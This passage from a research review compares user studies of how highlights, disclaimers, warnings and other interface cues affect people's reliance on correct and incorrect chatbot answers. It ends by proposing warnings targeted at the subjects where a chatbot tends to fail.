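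In a test on 120 correct and 120 incorrect answers, the second model gave a low rating to 6.0% of highlights in correct answers and 13.8% of those in incorrect answers. It gave a high rating to 79.2% and 73.0%, respectively. If half of all answers are correct, Bayes' rule implies that a low rating on a highlight reduces the chance that its answer is correct from 50% to about 30%, which is a useful warning. A high rating raises the chance only to 52%, and most highlights in incorrect answers would be rated high.

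### Telling readers what to check

A highlight may be more useful if it comes with a reason. In *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 18 people aged 18 to 26 reviewed two long AI-written texts before passing them to an imaginary teammate. They could make only five checks on each text. For one text, every sentence was labelled as having low, medium or high support. For the other, they used U-Lens, which ranked the most doubtful passages, explained what might be wrong with each and suggested how to check it. Both interfaces used the same method to estimate how reliable a sentence was.

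| Average per person | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes |
| Checks spent on text with no error | 1.75 of 5 | 0.13 of 5 |
| Correct verdicts after checking | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Quality of the note to the teammate (0–5) | 2.75 | 3.59 |

Every difference was significant except the one in correct verdicts. With so few people, the true effect on verdicts could be anywhere from zero to about 20 percentage points.

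U-Lens therefore made people much better at choosing which passages to check, but they still had to work out whether each one was wrong. Nearly all the passages they checked with U-Lens contained an error, so calling every one wrong would have scored close to 100%. People scored 72.5%, so in about a quarter of their checks they looked at a real error and did not identify it. They may have marked some of these passages as impossible to verify.

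Marking some passages can also lead readers to neglect the rest. One participant said that if U-Lens had not marked a sentence, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". Others reported reading the unmarked text less carefully. A reader who can make only five checks is probably better off with the list, but may be less likely to find an error that the software misses than they would be in plain text.

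### Disclaimers, highlights and implied answers

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured how three interventions affected people's use of good and bad advice. They asked 400 people to answer two difficult logic questions from the American law school admission test and to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographs of jars. People answered each question alone, then again after seeing advice from GPT-4o, and could earn a small bonus for accuracy. The researchers chose at random whether the advice on the logic questions was right or wrong.

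The advice came in one of four versions. The first was plain. The second ended with a sentence beginning "Remember to verify this information". The third highlighted words the model had given a low probability, using red for those below about 37% and pink for those between about 37% and about 61%. The fourth gave the argument or calculation but left people to work out the answer.

The table covers only cases where someone's first answer differed from the advice. For the jars, people count as following the advice if they moved more than halfway towards the suggested number. The gap is the difference, in percentage points, between how often people followed good advice and how often they followed bad advice.

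| Version | Logic: followed good advice | Logic: followed bad advice | Logic: gap | Jars: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 10 | 19 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 | 21 |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 14 | 22 |
| Implied answer | 58% | 37% | 21 | 0 |

On the logic questions, all three interventions made people less likely to follow bad advice. Highlighting did so largely by making people less likely to follow any advice. The share who rejected good advice rose from 34% to 48%, though the increase was not statistically significant. If the advice were right in 80% of such disagreements, people with highlighting would make the right choice 54% of the time, compared with 62% for plain advice and 68% for the disclaimer.

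The disclaimer was the only version that significantly improved people's judgement, and only on the logic questions. It increased the gap by 17 points, with a margin of error of about 20 points. The published test compares ratios instead and gives a p-value of 0.04. That test seems to be one-sided, because another comparison in the paper, between two rates of 0.80, has a p-value of 0.5. A two-sided test would probably give about 0.08. The result also rests on only two questions.

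If the effect is real, the limits on how people could check advice may plausibly explain why it appeared on one task and not the other. The researchers asked people not to use outside help, so they could only think again. Rereading a logic question can expose a bad argument, but looking at the jar again doesn't reveal the beans hidden in the middle. The disclaimer was also in the first person ("I may not have complete information about your context"), like the expressions of doubt that led people to check medical answers in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

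Highlighting low-probability words had a different weakness, because a low probability may mean only that the model had several ways to phrase the same point. The researchers also didn't tell participants how they had chosen the words. People who saw highlights rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful. Their confidence also rose more after wrong decisions about whether to follow the advice than after right ones.

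Leaving the answer implied made people work harder, but the extra effort did not always help. On the jar task, their time on the advice, relative to their time on the first estimate, was nearly twice that of people given plain advice. Many also ignored good advice, and the gap between good and bad advice disappeared.

### Warnings on every answer

Commercial chatbots usually show the same warning beneath every conversation, so readers can't use it to judge which answers are less reliable. It can help only if people notice it and it prompts them to check the answers.

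Greussing and colleagues, who ran the German experiment on sunscreen, also tested a general warning. In October 2023, they showed 508 people a chat about nanoparticles, first warning half of them that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and its information might be of poor quality. The warning had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found its answers. It made the chatbot seem slightly less objective, but by less than the minimum the researchers had set for a meaningful effect.

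More than half the participants failed a question on what they had been told about the data sources. Excluding them from the analysis made no real difference, so inattention alone doesn't explain the result. Participants' ratings were much more closely associated with their general attitude to chatbots than with the warning.

All the information in this experiment was correct, so a fall in credibility would have been an unwanted side effect. The general warning did little to reduce belief in correct answers, but the experiment didn't test whether it would protect readers from incorrect ones.

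Other evidence on whether warnings help is discouraging. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which the standard warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. They also cite a study in which measures focused on sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of particular false claims. The warning icon in Liao and Sundar's health experiment also had little effect by itself.

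Companies may still want warnings as legal protection, but Blanchard and colleagues doubt that warnings offer much. In one case, a tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website.

### A bundle of safety cues for older adults

A warning may have more effect when it includes advice on what to do next. Yu, Chen and colleagues, in *Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions*, showed 200 Chinese adults aged 60 or over screenshots of a chatbot answering two questions, one about travel or services and one about sleep and tiredness. Half of them also saw, below each answer, a row of labels such as "authoritative source A" and a short message that the answer might be incomplete and that they should check authoritative sources or consult a professional.

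| Outcome | Plain | With safety cues |
|---|---|---|
| Intention to verify (1–7) | 4.41 | 4.72 |
| Intention to rely on the answer (1–7) | 5.03 | 4.97 |
| Perceived trustworthiness (1–7) | 5.39 | 5.20 |
| Opened optional source information | 27% | 42% |

People who saw the cues were significantly more likely to say they would verify the answer, and they found it slightly less trustworthy. Their intention to rely on it did not change significantly. More people opened the source information panel, but the increase could be due to chance. Opening the panel also measured curiosity more than checking, because it contained only a brief, neutral note.

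Because the source labels and the message were added together, the design can't show which one made the difference. They might even have worked against each other. Source labels often raise trust, and these named no actual source, while the message gave people a reason for doubt. The message alone could have had a larger effect, but testing this would take separate groups for each cue.

Yu and colleagues also report better "trust calibration", which they calculated as people's intention to rely on the answer minus their intention to verify it, with both on a common scale. A person who plans to check more scores better on this index whether or not the answer needs checking. None of the answers in the experiment was wrong, so the index can't measure whether people's trust matched the chatbot's accuracy.

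### Comparing the remedies by one test

The table below compares the main remedies by their effects on right and wrong answers. Its figures for advice come from the logic questions.

| Remedy | Effect on right answers | Effect on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| High instead of low confidence mark (*When Should I Trust This?*) | Perceived accuracy up about 0.15 | Up about 0.15 |
| Colours on every phrase (Do and colleagues) | Not measured separately | Not measured separately |
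| Ranked and explained doubts (Mei and colleagues) | Not measured separately | Not measured separately |
| Highlights on improbable words (Bo and colleagues) | Followed 14 points less | Followed 18 points less |
| Implied answer (Bo and colleagues) | Followed 8 points less | Followed 19 points less |
| Disclaimer after the advice (Bo and colleagues) | Followed 5 points more | Followed 12 points less |
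| Warning about data sources (Greussing and colleagues) | No significant change | Not tested |
| Bundle of safety cues (Yu and colleagues) | Trust down about 0.2 | Not tested |
| Warning icon (Liao and Sundar) | Not tested | Little or no change |

Only the disclaimer after the advice significantly improved the balance between right and wrong answers, but not on the jar task. Most of the other remedies either moved belief in both kinds of answer in the same direction or were tested on only one kind. Several gaps in the table would be easy to fill. For example, repeating the Chinese trial with one correct and one incorrect answer would show whether people's stronger intention to verify protects them from errors.

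Telling people where a system tends to fail is more promising. Blanchard and colleagues report that descriptions of an AI's typical errors helped people detect mistakes and rely on it more appropriately in three kinds of task, though they consider the evidence limited.

Such a warning could help readers more than a general one. Suppose a chatbot correctly answers 72 of 80 questions on common subjects and 8 of 20 on obscure ones, or 80 of 100 overall. A warning on the obscure subjects would appear on 12 of its 20 wrong answers (60%) and 8 of its 80 right ones (10%). If the warning lowered acceptance by 40 percentage points wherever it appeared, it would improve discrimination by 20 points (40 × (0.6 − 0.1)), by the formula given earlier for expressions of doubt. The same warning on every answer would leave discrimination unchanged because it would lower acceptance of right and wrong answers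 equally.

To use this warning, the operator would only have to test the chatbot on many questions, find the subjects where it often fails, and recognise those subjects when users ask about them. The operator wouldn't need to know how confident the model was in each answer. The warning would still miss the 8 wrong answers on common subjects, and readers might trust those answers more because they had no warning.
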